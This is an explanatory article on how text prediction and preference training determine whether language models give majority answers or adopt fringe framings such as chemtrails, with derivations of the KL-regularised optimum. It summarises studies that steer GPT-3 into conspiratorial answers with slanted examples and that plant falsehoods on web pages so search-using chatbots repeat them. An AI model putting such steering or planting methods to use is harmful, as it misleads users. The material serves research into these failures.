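# Majority views and fringe framings in language models: what text prediction produces and what preference training changes

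## Text prediction, preference training, and what counts as a majority or fringe view

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models and get their behaviour from two broad stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict a very large collection of writing, which includes nearly every published opinion, from those of atmospheric physicists to those of people who believe airliners are poisoning the public. In the second, it learns to produce the kind of answer that people, or graders standing in for them, prefer. Which opinions a chatbot voices, and how easily the wording of a question changes that, depends on how each stage affects the probabilities.

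### Predicting text

In the first stage of training, the model processes a stretch of text from a collection of writing, called the corpus, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The model produced by repeating this across the whole corpus, before any other training, is called a base model.

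To write, the software draws one token from the model's distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. If x is the prompt and y a continuation of T tokens, the probability of the whole continuation is a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here π stands for the model, and everything to the right of the bar is what the prediction depends on, which in every factor includes the prompt. So a base model has a distribution over possible continuations for each prompt rather than a single answer to a question, and rewording the prompt changes that distribution.

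This stage does not reward answering questions in itself. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and a calendar note about the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the later training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Lambert notes that a base model asked for the capital of France might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since the text could plausibly be a list of questions. Truth affects the predictions indirectly, because a true sentence gets a high probability where writers of that kind of text usually write it.

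### Training on preferences

The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI first trained the base model on roughly ten thousand examples of instructions with good responses, so that it would reply to a question instead of extending it. The resulting model serves as the reference model in the later steps.

Then come the preferences. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a judge picks the better one. OpenAI collected such comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict the choices by giving each answer a single score, r(x, y). The usual assumption, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, is that the difference between two scores fixes how often judges choose one answer over the other. In the form that *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*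 (2024) uses, with the prompt written in:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Equal scores mean that judges split evenly between two answers. A gap of 1 means that they choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, so judges who split 80 to 20 produce a gap of about 1.4. The same split produces the same gap whether judges chose the answer because it was correct, because it was polite or because it sounded familiar.

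In the last step the model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model towards whatever scored well. The objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The prompt x comes from a training set D, and the answer y comes from π, the model in training. The symbol 𝔼 means an average, so the first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far π has moved from the reference model, π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers π writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows when π often writes answers that π_ref would almost never write.

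The number β sets the price of that movement. Lambert gives the reason for charging one at all: the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a model that chases its scores without restraint ends up exploiting its mistakes. In practice the price is low. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model costs about 0.23 of a point of reward whenever the model writes it, which a modest lead in the judges' favour easily covers. (The objective has an exact solution, which makes the size of this effect calculable.)

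Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but trains the model directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Training against a written specification changes how answers are judged. The developer writes down how the model should behave, and a grading model assesses answers against that text.

Developers have added much to the training process since 2022. Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as going through many rounds of training, with a growing share of computing power spent on reinforcement learning for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Programs mostly can't check tone or how a model handles a user's premises, so developers still train these largely with instruction examples and preferences.

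### The white trails behind aircraft

Aircraft trails can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Jet exhaust contains water vapour. In air that is cold and humid enough, the vapour condenses on particles such as soot, and the droplets freeze into a line of ice crystals called a condensation trail, or contrail. According to the US EPA's *Information on Contrails from Aircraft* (2026), a contrail disappears within seconds or minutes in dry air and can last longer than a day in very humid air. The chemtrails theory is that the trails are chemicals someone releases deliberately to control the weather, the population or people's minds. Tingley and Wagner (2017), in *Solar geoengineering and the chemtrails conspiracy on social media*, trace the theory to a 1999 online essay.

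A person could bring this subject to a language model in at least three ways:

- as a neutral question: "Why do some planes leave white trails that last for hours?"
- as a question in the theory's vocabulary: "What are they putting in the chemtrails to make them last for hours?"
- as the opening of a forum post for the model to continue: "Day four of heavy spraying over the valley. By noon the whole sky was a grid, and"

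Each describes the same sky but in a different register, meaning the vocabulary, tone and habits of argument typical of a community of writers. A cue is any feature of a prompt that is more common in one register than in another, such as "spraying", or "they" used without saying who. A framing is an assumption built into a prompt, as distinct from its question. The chemtrails question is about which ingredient is being added, and its framing is that somebody is adding one.

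Cues and framings often appear together, but either can appear without the other. Tingley and Wagner mention a tweet reporting an expert consensus that chemtrails do not exist, which contains the theory's main cue but not its framing. The question "Which agency pays for the aerosol programme over my county?" has the framing but uses purely bureaucratic language. Cues can also be ambiguous. When Tingley and Wagner searched for "SRM", short for solar radiation management, their results included posts about supplier relationship management. Cues also change over time. *Conspiracy spillovers and geoengineering*, a study of 13 years of tweets, found that chemtrail posts began using the wording of climate action and climate justice in 2018.

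Questions in the theory's own vocabulary are probably not rare. The University of New Hampshire Carsey School's *Can the Government Control Hurricanes?* reports a 2025 survey of 1,134 US adults, in which 28% said they would be likely to consult an AI program about a scientific topic. These respondents agreed with conspiracy statements more often than the others did.

### Unusual views that are not alike

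Sorting views into normal and strange is too coarse, because at least five different kinds of view can be classed as strange.

- A rare view is one that few people hold. Buck, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States*, surveyed 3,076 Americans and asked for the first thing that came to mind about solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Ten people responded with strong support. Yet the US National Academies had proposed a research programme of $100–200 million in 2021, so backing research was hardly eccentric among specialists.
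- A minority value is a commitment about what matters that most people do not share. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, mention a vegan asking for a recipe. No measurement could show the vegan to be mistaken about what to care about.
- A false belief gets the facts wrong, and need involve no plot. Someone who denies that the summer sun stays up all day at the South Pole holds one. Only 40% of the Carsey School's respondents agreed that it does, and many of the others probably just did not know.
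- A conspiracy theory explains events by a secret plan, and explains missing evidence by a cover-up. The chemtrails theory does both.
- A true claim can sound like a conspiracy theory. "Governments have paid for aircraft to spray chemicals into clouds to change the weather" is an accurate description of cloud seeding, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) dates to the 1940s.

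Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and 10% choose lower taxes on the wealthy. They treat the answers as preferences to be represented, but part of the disagreement is about what would work, which evidence can help settle. The polar sun example also involves a conspiracy theory, since flat-Earth believers deny both the polar sun and the South Pole.

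A fringe framing is one that a small minority holds and that people who have examined the evidence reject. Both conditions are necessary. A judge who simply favoured familiar views would mark down vegans and people asking about cloud seeding along with people who believe in chemtrails.

Buck and colleagues dispute the word "fringe" for the chemtrails theory. In their survey, 20% called the theory somewhat or completely true, 41% called it false and 39% were unsure. Their objection is reasonable if "fringe" refers to the number of believers, though the label fits best if only firm believers count, since 10% said "completely true". The label is much harder to dispute if it refers to the evidence. Of 77 specialists in contrails and atmospheric deposition who answered a survey, 76 had never come across signs of a secret spraying programme.

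### Three kinds of majority

"The majority view" is just as ambiguous. The text majority is the most common view in the corpus. The rater majority is the view preferred by most raters, the people who judge pairs of answers. The expert consensus is the view most specialists hold. These views coincide on many subjects, where nobody needs to specify which one is meant, but they differ on geoengineering.

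Tingley and Wagner used software to classify more than five million public English-language posts on the subject from May 2008 to May 2017. The software classified 61% as spreading the chemtrails theory, 6% as neutral science reporting and a quarter as off topic. They also asked a sample of 1,000 Americans about the theory in 2016. A quarter said they were unsure, but after pollsters pressed for a best guess, 61% of the whole sample called the theory false and 39% called it true. The posts were therefore heavily weighted toward a theory that a moderate majority of the public judged false and specialists rejected almost unanimously.

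Neither percentage transfers directly to a language model. The search terms included "chemtrails" and "HAARP", an Alaskan research transmitter popular with believers, which skews the count toward believers' posts. Twitter supplied 77% of the posts. In a smaller sample, well over half of the tweets promoted the theory, compared with 21% of public Facebook posts and 13% of posts elsewhere. A training corpus also includes encyclopaedias, textbooks and news, so the majority view of contrails in its text depends on what the developer included, and quite possibly on whether one counts pages containing "contrail" or "chemtrail".

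Raters are not a sample of the public either, since developers recruit and instruct them, and they compare answers instead of reporting beliefs. But as in the forced guess, a rater who must pick an answer cannot reply "unsure". If raters did split 61 to 39 between a contrail answer and a chemtrail answer, the Bradley–Terry formula would put the two answers' scores about 0.45 apart. That gap would reflect the raters' division, and the specialists' near-unanimity would affect it only through the instructions or the raters' own checking.

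### Two claims about preference training

The first claim is that preference training makes the majority view the model's default, meaning the answer it gives when the prompt doesn't favor any view. The neutral question about white trails tests this claim, which is incomplete until someone specifies which majority. The second claim is that preference training makes a model reject a fringe framing, so that a person who asks what "they" put in chemtrails gets the same explanation about ice and humidity as someone who asks the neutral question.

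Dierking and colleagues separate default collapse, in which a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective, from in-context steerability, its ability to express a given perspective when the prompt asks for it. A model can have a strong default and remain easy to steer, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. An assistant may suggest a chicken dish to a stranger, but it should drop the suggestion on learning that the user is vegan. With chemtrails, the same responsiveness could lead the assistant to accept a false premise.

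The forum post is harder to score than either question. Whoever wrote it may be a believer, or a novelist who needs a believer's monologue. A model that writes the monologue has followed an instruction without asserting anything about the sky. Rejecting the framing might mean declining to continue the post, or it might equally mean continuing it and then dropping the believer's voice when the next question is sincere.

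## Why a text predictor reproduces minority registers when prompted for them

Give a base model the opening of the forum post about heavy spraying, and it will very probably continue as a believer in chemtrails would. Believers wrote only a small part of its corpus, but this matters much less than one might expect. The argument has three premises:

1. The corpus contains many kinds of writer, who contradict one another. A single document is usually more consistent than the corpus, because one person or one institution wrote it.
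2. Predicting the rest of a document well requires working out, from the part so far, what kind of writer produced it. After "By noon the whole sky was a grid, and", a model that ignored this would spread its probability over weather reports, town planning and chemtrails. Training would penalise it for that, since the next words are fairly predictable to anyone who recognises the genre.
3. The same inference shapes what the model writes. A base model processes a prompt exactly as it would the first lines of a document.

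If all three premises hold, a base model continues a prompt in the register the prompt suggests, even when that register is rare in the corpus, and regardless of whether the prompt's claims are true.

The first premise is a fairly safe description of the web, although forum threads have several authors and software writes some pages. The other two are claims about what training produces. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested them on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both sets, including statements that contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements by a single author. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles without labels identifying who wrote them.

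About 31% of the articles the network then produced fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second and 36% only the third, close to the shares in the training data. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token 98% of the time. That state also affected the output. When Andreas started the network from the average state for the first kind of author, its text fitted that kind 89% of the time. The network could write as an author with consistent opinions about the invented world, even though it had none as a whole.

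No group in this encyclopedia is a small minority, so Andreas adds a second example, a sentence that begins by introducing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes they are, so this opening is unlikely. But once the sentence has begun that way, predicting the evidence depends on what else a person with that belief would think, and the belief's rarity has little effect on what follows.

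### The arithmetic of cues

The argument can be written as a mixture. Let x be the prompt, y a continuation and s a kind of source:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid x)\, P(y \mid s, x)$$

The first factor is the probability that a source of kind s wrote the prompt. The second is the probability that such a source would continue it with y.

Suppose there are only two kinds of source, fringe (F) and mainstream (M), and that fringe writers produced 3% of the text about aircraft trails. Before any cue, the odds of a fringe source are 3 to 97, or about 0.031. Now the prompt contains a cue, c, that is 60 times more common in fringe text than in mainstream text. This number is the cue's likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it:

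$$\frac{P(F \mid c)}{P(M \mid c)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(M)} \times \frac{P(c \mid F)}{P(c \mid M)} = \frac{0.03}{0.97} \times 60 \approx 1.86$$

Odds of 1.86 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 65%. A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise the odds to about 111 to 1, or 99%.

To get from sources to answers, suppose also that a fringe source would say that the trails are chemicals 90% of the time, and a mainstream source 1% of the time. (All of these numbers are invented for illustration.)

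| Cues in the prompt | Odds of a fringe source | Fringe share | Chance of the "chemicals" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 3% | 4% |
| One | 1.86 | 65% | 59% |
| Two | 111 | 99% | 89% |

The model and the corpus are the same in every row. Mainstream text starts with an advantage of about 32 to 1, but a single word can outweigh it.

When the fringe share is 65%, an answer usually stays mostly with one view instead of mixing the two in that proportion. The model's own output becomes part of the text it continues, so its first sentence supplies new cues for the second. If the first sentence happens to be one a believer would write, the fringe share rises further and the rest of the answer tends to take the same view. Repeated runs of the one-cue prompt should therefore give some answers about aerosols and others about ice crystals, with fairly few that mix the two.

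Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, within each kind of text, the presence of one cue doesn't change the probability of the other. Real cues usually violate this assumption. For example, mainstream writers seldom use the word "chemtrails", but those who do are often debunking the theory and so have to mention "spraying" too. If "spraying" appears in 60% of the fringe texts that contain "chemtrails" and in 20% of the mainstream texts that contain it, the second cue multiplies the odds by only 3, and the fringe share reaches 85% instead of 99%.

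"Spraying" is an ordinary word in farming and "grid" is an ordinary word in town planning, so neither is much of a cue alone. But a prompt that uses both words to describe the sky points strongly to the chemtrail community.

Two kinds of source are also too few, since the forum post could have been written by a believer, a novelist or a parodist. Which of them wrote it hardly affects the next few sentences, because all three would continue in the believer's voice. The difference appears later, for instance if the novelist's narrator goes home and the story turns to his marriage.

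### From in-context learning to simulators

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same mixture to explain a different ability, in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt with no further training. For example, GPT-3, a large model that OpenAI released in 2020, continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish" when the prompt begins with "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian". In Xie and colleagues' account, each training document comes from a hidden concept, such as the usual layout of a short biography, and the model's predictions weight each concept by how well it explains the prompt.

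They proved that, under certain conditions, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. On a logarithmic scale, each example adds a roughly constant amount of evidence. Cues add up in the same way. The natural logarithm of the odds starts at −3.5 and each cue adds 4.1, so it reaches 0.6 after one cue and 4.7 after two.

The proof's conditions indicate where the arithmetic should fail. The proof assumes that the model has fitted its training distribution exactly and that the training data includes the right concept. That concept must also differ from each rival by more than the noise from stringing unrelated examples together, which arises because documents on the web rarely look like a list of prompts. The question about which agency pays for the aerosol programme could well fail this last condition, since its wording gives a model little evidence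 of whether a believer or an auditor is asking.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial documents generated from hidden concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and the networks' ability to learn from the examples depended on the hidden concepts. But the order of the examples also affected the results, even though a product of likelihood ratios is the same in any order.

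The best-known vocabulary for this idea comes from *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus. It compares a text predictor to the laws of physics, which are distinct from the objects that obey them. The trained model is the simulator, and the characters and events in the text it generates are simulacra. The prompt sets the starting conditions. A simulacrum can have opinions and goals that the model does not have, and the model would continue a character with the opposite goals just as readily. In janus's terms, training rewards being realistic rather than correct, which includes predicting people faithfully where they are likely to be wrong. The essay also quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who likened GPT-3 to a chameleon.

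Andreas reached a similar position a few months later in more formal terms. Writers have beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate something, and produce text. A language model is a smoothed version of the distribution of text that results. On this account it makes little sense to ask what a base model believes about contrails, because only the author it is modelling in a particular context has a belief on the subject. (The persona selection model, a later account of chatbots, treats the Assistant as one of these characters.)

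The word "simulator" can suggest that the network contains a working copy of a believer's mind and runs it to predict what the believer would write. The mixture formula doesn't require this. It describes only how likely one piece of text is to follow another, and a network could get those probabilities right in another way.

### Two early experiments

Researchers had seen the effect before any of these accounts appeared. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, examined whether extremists could misuse GPT-3, then a text predictor without preference training. Part of their study concerned QAnon, a conspiracy theory based on anonymous posts by "Q", supposedly a government insider.

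Researchers first asked GPT-3 factual questions about QAnon. The answers were neutral and mostly accurate, and one was that there was no evidence that Q was a military intelligence official. The researchers then put three question-and-answer pairs, written from a believer's standpoint, before the same questions. The answers became consistently conspiratorial, and Q was now identified as a military intelligence official. When the researchers asked whether QAnon was antisemitic, the original answer was that Q had posted antisemitic comments, but the answer after the slanted examples was that QAnon was not antisemitic.

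Three question-and-answer pairs contain dozens of words and many cues, so the mixture predicts this kind of change. The first set of questions named the movement and asked about its doctrines, but the model answered them neutrally. The name was probably a fairly weak cue, because journalists and encyclopaedists were also writing about QAnon by then. The model wrote in a believer's voice only after it was given examples that assumed the theory was true.

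McGuffie and Newhouse contrast this with GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, which they had trained further for hours on extremist texts to make it write in an extremist register. The resulting model kept the tone of those texts whatever the prompt. With GPT-3, the prompt alone was enough. The paper's sample outputs, each from the first or second attempt, show that a prompt could switch the voice completely, but the paper gives no count of how often this happened.

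In *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation*, Levy, Saxon and Wang (2021) counted how often GPT-2 affirmed conspiracy theories when prompts did little more than name the topic. They took conspiracy topics from Wikipedia and kept the 17 that most crowdworkers recognised, including the Moon landing, climate change and the death of Marilyn Monroe. GPT-2 wrote 20 continuations for each topic, making 340 per setting. Seven crowdworkers judged whether each continuation affirmed a known conspiracy theory, and the researchers rechecked those with clear support.

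Nearly 10% of continuations from the largest of three versions of GPT-2 affirmed a theory, compared with about half that share from the middle version and a little over 1% from the smallest. Levy and colleagues conclude that smaller models retain less of their training data. This is plausible and fits the idea that a better predictor reproduces more of the corpus, including minority registers. But a very small model may also write too incoherently for its text to count as affirming anything.

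They also varied the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's distribution before each token is drawn. A low temperature favours tokens that were already probable. Lowering it generally raised the share of conspiracy text, with a slight drop when the software always took the single most probable token. If conspiracy text were simply a rare continuation of these prompts, its share should have fallen as the temperature did. The rise was clearest for UFOs, 9/11, the Holocaust, the flat Earth, the Illuminati and the Moon landing.

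Levy and colleagues take this as a sign of deep memorisation. Another explanation is that a conspiratorial continuation may have been the likely one for some of these openings, however small its share of the whole corpus. This is plausible for the flat Earth or the Illuminati, which few people mention except in connection with the theory, but much less so for the Holocaust, where histories vastly outnumber denials. Temperature acts on single tokens, so a common opening phrase could also have led into an uncommon claim. The experiment does not establish which explanation is right.

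### When almost all the text is fringe

Some expressions occur almost nowhere outside a fringe community, so one of them can be enough to identify a prompt as fringe text. If a term is 3,000 times more common in fringe text than in other text on a subject, fringe text can make up only 3% of what people have written about the subject and still account for 99% of the text that uses the term. A text predictor given a prompt with that term will therefore probably continue it with the fringe view.

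This problem appeared in search engines first. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) call a search term a "data void" when the relevant material is scarce, absent or deeply problematic. One mundane example is a Texas town of about 500 people, for which the results were mostly software-generated pages. Their most serious example is a phrase about race and crime that hardly anyone but white supremacists used on websites. One man searched for it, eventually came to believe what he found, and in 2015 murdered nine people at a church in Charleston.

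News coverage of the killings then filled the void as journalists and others began using the phrase, and white nationalists moved to a new phrase. A term's likelihood ratio therefore depends on the corpus's collection date, and a model trained on an older corpus can have a void where the current web has none. "Chemtrails" is not a void, because scientists, reporters and fact-checkers have all written about the word, many of them to reject the theory. A term that a chemtrail group coined last month could easily be a void.

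Recent tests of data voids show what happens when nearly everything available on a term comes from one side. The tests use chatbots that search the web. Unlike base models, these chatbots have had preference training, and they get the scarce text from search results added to the prompt rather than from the training corpus.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 with 13 prompts about Russian disinformation. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. But only 5% of the 416 answers in their study supported the false claim, and 8% cited the network, usually while casting doubt on it. Nearly all the citations came in answers to very specific prompts on matters that reputable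 outlets had not covered.

The researchers conclude that gaps in the available information explain the citations better than a deliberate effort to influence AI systems does. The evidence for the gaps is good, but it is weaker as evidence against a deliberate effort, because anyone attempting one would do well to write about subjects that nobody else covers. The researchers also acknowledge that people can create such gaps on purpose.

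In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) invented 56 harmless falsehoods on subjects with little or no existing coverage, published one web page for each, and questioned ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Sonar Pro about them. Material from the planted pages appeared in 31% of answers, and in 42% where search engines could find the pages more easily. Only about a quarter of the answers that used or cited a page included a warning about it.

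The 31% and the 5% measure different things. Guerra and colleagues counted any answer that included the planted page, even with a warning, while Alyukov and colleagues counted answers that supported the falsehood. The newer study also guaranteed that nobody had published a rebuttal.

Its other result is more directly relevant to the mixture. The researchers asked every question in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, and the sceptical wording helped only slightly. The study was too small to rule out modest effects, but a weak effect is unsurprising, because tone can shift weight between kinds of source only if more than one kind is present.

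### Language as a cue

The language of a prompt can similarly narrow the relevant text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched CulturaX, an open training corpus, for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Such material matched 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, but between 3% and 24% of documents that mention particular political leaders and institutions. These views are not fringe in the sense used for chemtrails, but they too can make up a much larger share of the text relevant to a given question than of the corpus as a whole.

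Researchers gave Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, additional training on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on the same amount of other state-controlled news, or of general Chinese web text, had a smaller effect.

Commercial chatbots show a similar difference between languages. Waight and colleagues found that human raters who compared answers to the same political questions judged the Chinese version more favourable than the English one in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries, answers in the national language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free, and Good Authority, a political science site, reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5. The researchers acknowledge that each of these results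 has other possible explanations. For example, ordinary Chinese writers may be more favourable to China than English ones are. Language would still be a cue in that case, but the text would differ for another reason.

### One network without separate voices

One objection is that a neural network uses the same weights to predict every kind of writer, rather than storing a believer and a meteorologist separately and choosing between them. Every training document adjusts those weights, so what the network learns from one kind of writer alters its predictions about the others. Most prompts also never occurred in the corpus. Janus emphasizes that people can describe an effectively unlimited number of new situations by combining familiar words, so a good predictor has to learn how the combinations work, and a stored collection of what particular writers said would be of little use to it.

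Part of the reply is that the formula doesn't depend on compartments, because it is an identity in probability theory and holds for any way of sorting sources into kinds. This defence is somewhat weak, since an identity alone gives no predictions. The mixture describes real models only if we also assume that a trained model's probabilities resemble those of its corpus and that cues shift them roughly as they would in the corpus.

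There is decent evidence that networks track the source of a text to some extent without being explicitly trained to. Besides the invented encyclopedia, Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without star ratings. A single unit in the network came to indicate whether a reviewer liked the product, matching the ratings 92% of the time. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints. Andreas interprets results on TruthfulQA, a test built from popular misconceptions, similarly.

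But the objection is right about the details. When Waight and colleagues trained their model on Chinese articles, its answers in other languages shifted too, most of all in languages whose writing systems share tokens with Chinese. That would not happen if the model kept the voices fully separate. Andreas also gives an example of a GPT-3 model failing to write as a consistent author. The narrator of its story had never eaten grilled cheese before his mother died, but two sentences later she had always made it for him when he was a child. No kind of writer in the corpus is likely to have produced that contradiction, except by mistake.

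Generalisation also lets a model write new fringe text, rather than only repeat chemtrail posts that somebody had already written. It can write a believer's account of a storm that happened after its training ended, or put the theory into a sonnet. Levy and colleagues distinguish memorised theories, which match the training text exactly, from generalised ones, which express the same ideas in new words, and hallucinated ones, which match no existing theory. They couldn't separate the first two in practice because they had no access to GPT-2's training data.

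So the percentages in the table are not forecasts for any real model, and only weaker predictions about base models remain. A voice that hardly ever appears after a neutral prompt can dominate after a cued one. The effects of cues should add up, with most of the change coming over a short stretch and later cues making little difference.

Cues for the mainstream register should also work, and this is probably the easiest prediction to test. Suppose the chemtrails prompt, with its 65% fringe share, also mentions the journal and the ice-crystal measurements that an atmospheric chemist would cite. If those details together are 60 times more common in mainstream text than in fringe text, the fringe share falls back to 3%, even though the prompt still contains the word "chemtrails".

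## Why preference training makes one view the default answer

When asked the same neutral question repeatedly, a base model gives a range of views. After preference training, it tends to give one view nearly every time. The training objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate which view training should favor and how strongly.

### The exact solution

For one prompt, the objective is the average reward of the model's answers minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of which model maximises it. The proof starts from a candidate:

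$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward as β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). If this expression replaces the reward in the objective, the reference model cancels out:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

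Z(x) depends only on the rewards and the reference model, so training can't change it. The KL divergence on the right is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best solution. Under π*, an answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

Z(x) also cancels when one compares two answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between their rewards is log(p/(1−p)), where p is the share of raters who prefer y to y'. Substituting this gives:

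$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y' \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Slocum and colleagues state the same result as π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p^(1/β). It also applies to DPO, which has the same optimum. Because of the exponent 1/β, training at the usual values of β, between 0.01 and 0.1, raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100.

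The table below shows how often the trained model would give the answer that more raters prefer if the reference model were equally likely to give either answer.

| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 60% | 98.2% |
| 55 to 45 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 61 to 39 | 61% | 98.9% | over 99.9999% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

An 80 to 20 split is odds of 4 to 1, and 4 to the 10th power is about a million. The 61 to 39 row matches the forced guesses about chemtrails in Tingley and Wagner's survey. If raters split the same way between a contrail answer and a chemtrail answer, a model trained at β = 0.1 would give the chemtrail answer to the neutral question about once in 90 attempts.

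This calculation has the same form as the earlier one for cues, which multiplied the odds of a fringe source by a likelihood ratio. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* develops this reading, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. However, a cue shifts the odds only for the prompt that contains it, while training changes the model's weights.

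These percentages describe the optimum that training moves toward, and a real training run may stop well short of it. The calculation also assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' split exactly.

### When the text and the raters disagree

The majority view in the training text enters the formula through the reference probability, and the majority view among raters enters through p. Only p is raised to the power 1/β. The common claim that a chatbot favours the majority view in its training text leaves out the raters.

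Suppose the reference model, following its corpus, gives view A 70% of the time and view B 30%, while raters prefer B by 60 to 40. Before preference training, the odds of B are 3 to 7, or about 0.43. At β = 0.1, training multiplies these odds by the raters' odds of 1.5 raised to the 10th power, which is about 58. The new odds are about 25 to 1, so the trained model gives B 96% of the time, even though the raters' majority for B was smaller than the corpus's majority for A. A would remain the default only if the reference model favoured it by more than 58 to 1, or about 98% of the time.

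A large enough β changes which answer is more likely. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive the β at which two answers become equally likely. It equals the gap in reward divided by the gap in log reference probability. For A and B it is 0.41/0.85, or about 0.48, several times the usual values. They tested the formula in a small simulation where one answer had the higher reward (1.0 against 0.75) and the other had the higher reference probability. The formula gives a switch at β = 0.132, and the more likely answer changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

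If raters split evenly, the reward gap is zero and the reference odds don't change, whatever the value of β, so a 70 to 30 lean in the text remains 70 to 30. The claim that a model "favours the majority in its training text" is therefore true only where raters do not favour the other view, and preference training adds to that majority only where raters lean towards it.

The formula has no term for expert consensus, so consensus affects the result only through what raters prefer or what the reference model writes.

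### Typicality bias

Raters do lean towards the text majority in one respect, which is that people tend to prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They relate it to findings in psychology, such as that people come to like things through repeated exposure and tend to judge easily read statements to be truer. Leaving out a noise term, their model of the reward is:

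$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here r_true is the quality of the answer, and α is the strength of the bias. The reference probability serves as a measure of familiarity. When this reward goes into the exact solution, the second term becomes another power of the reference probability:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

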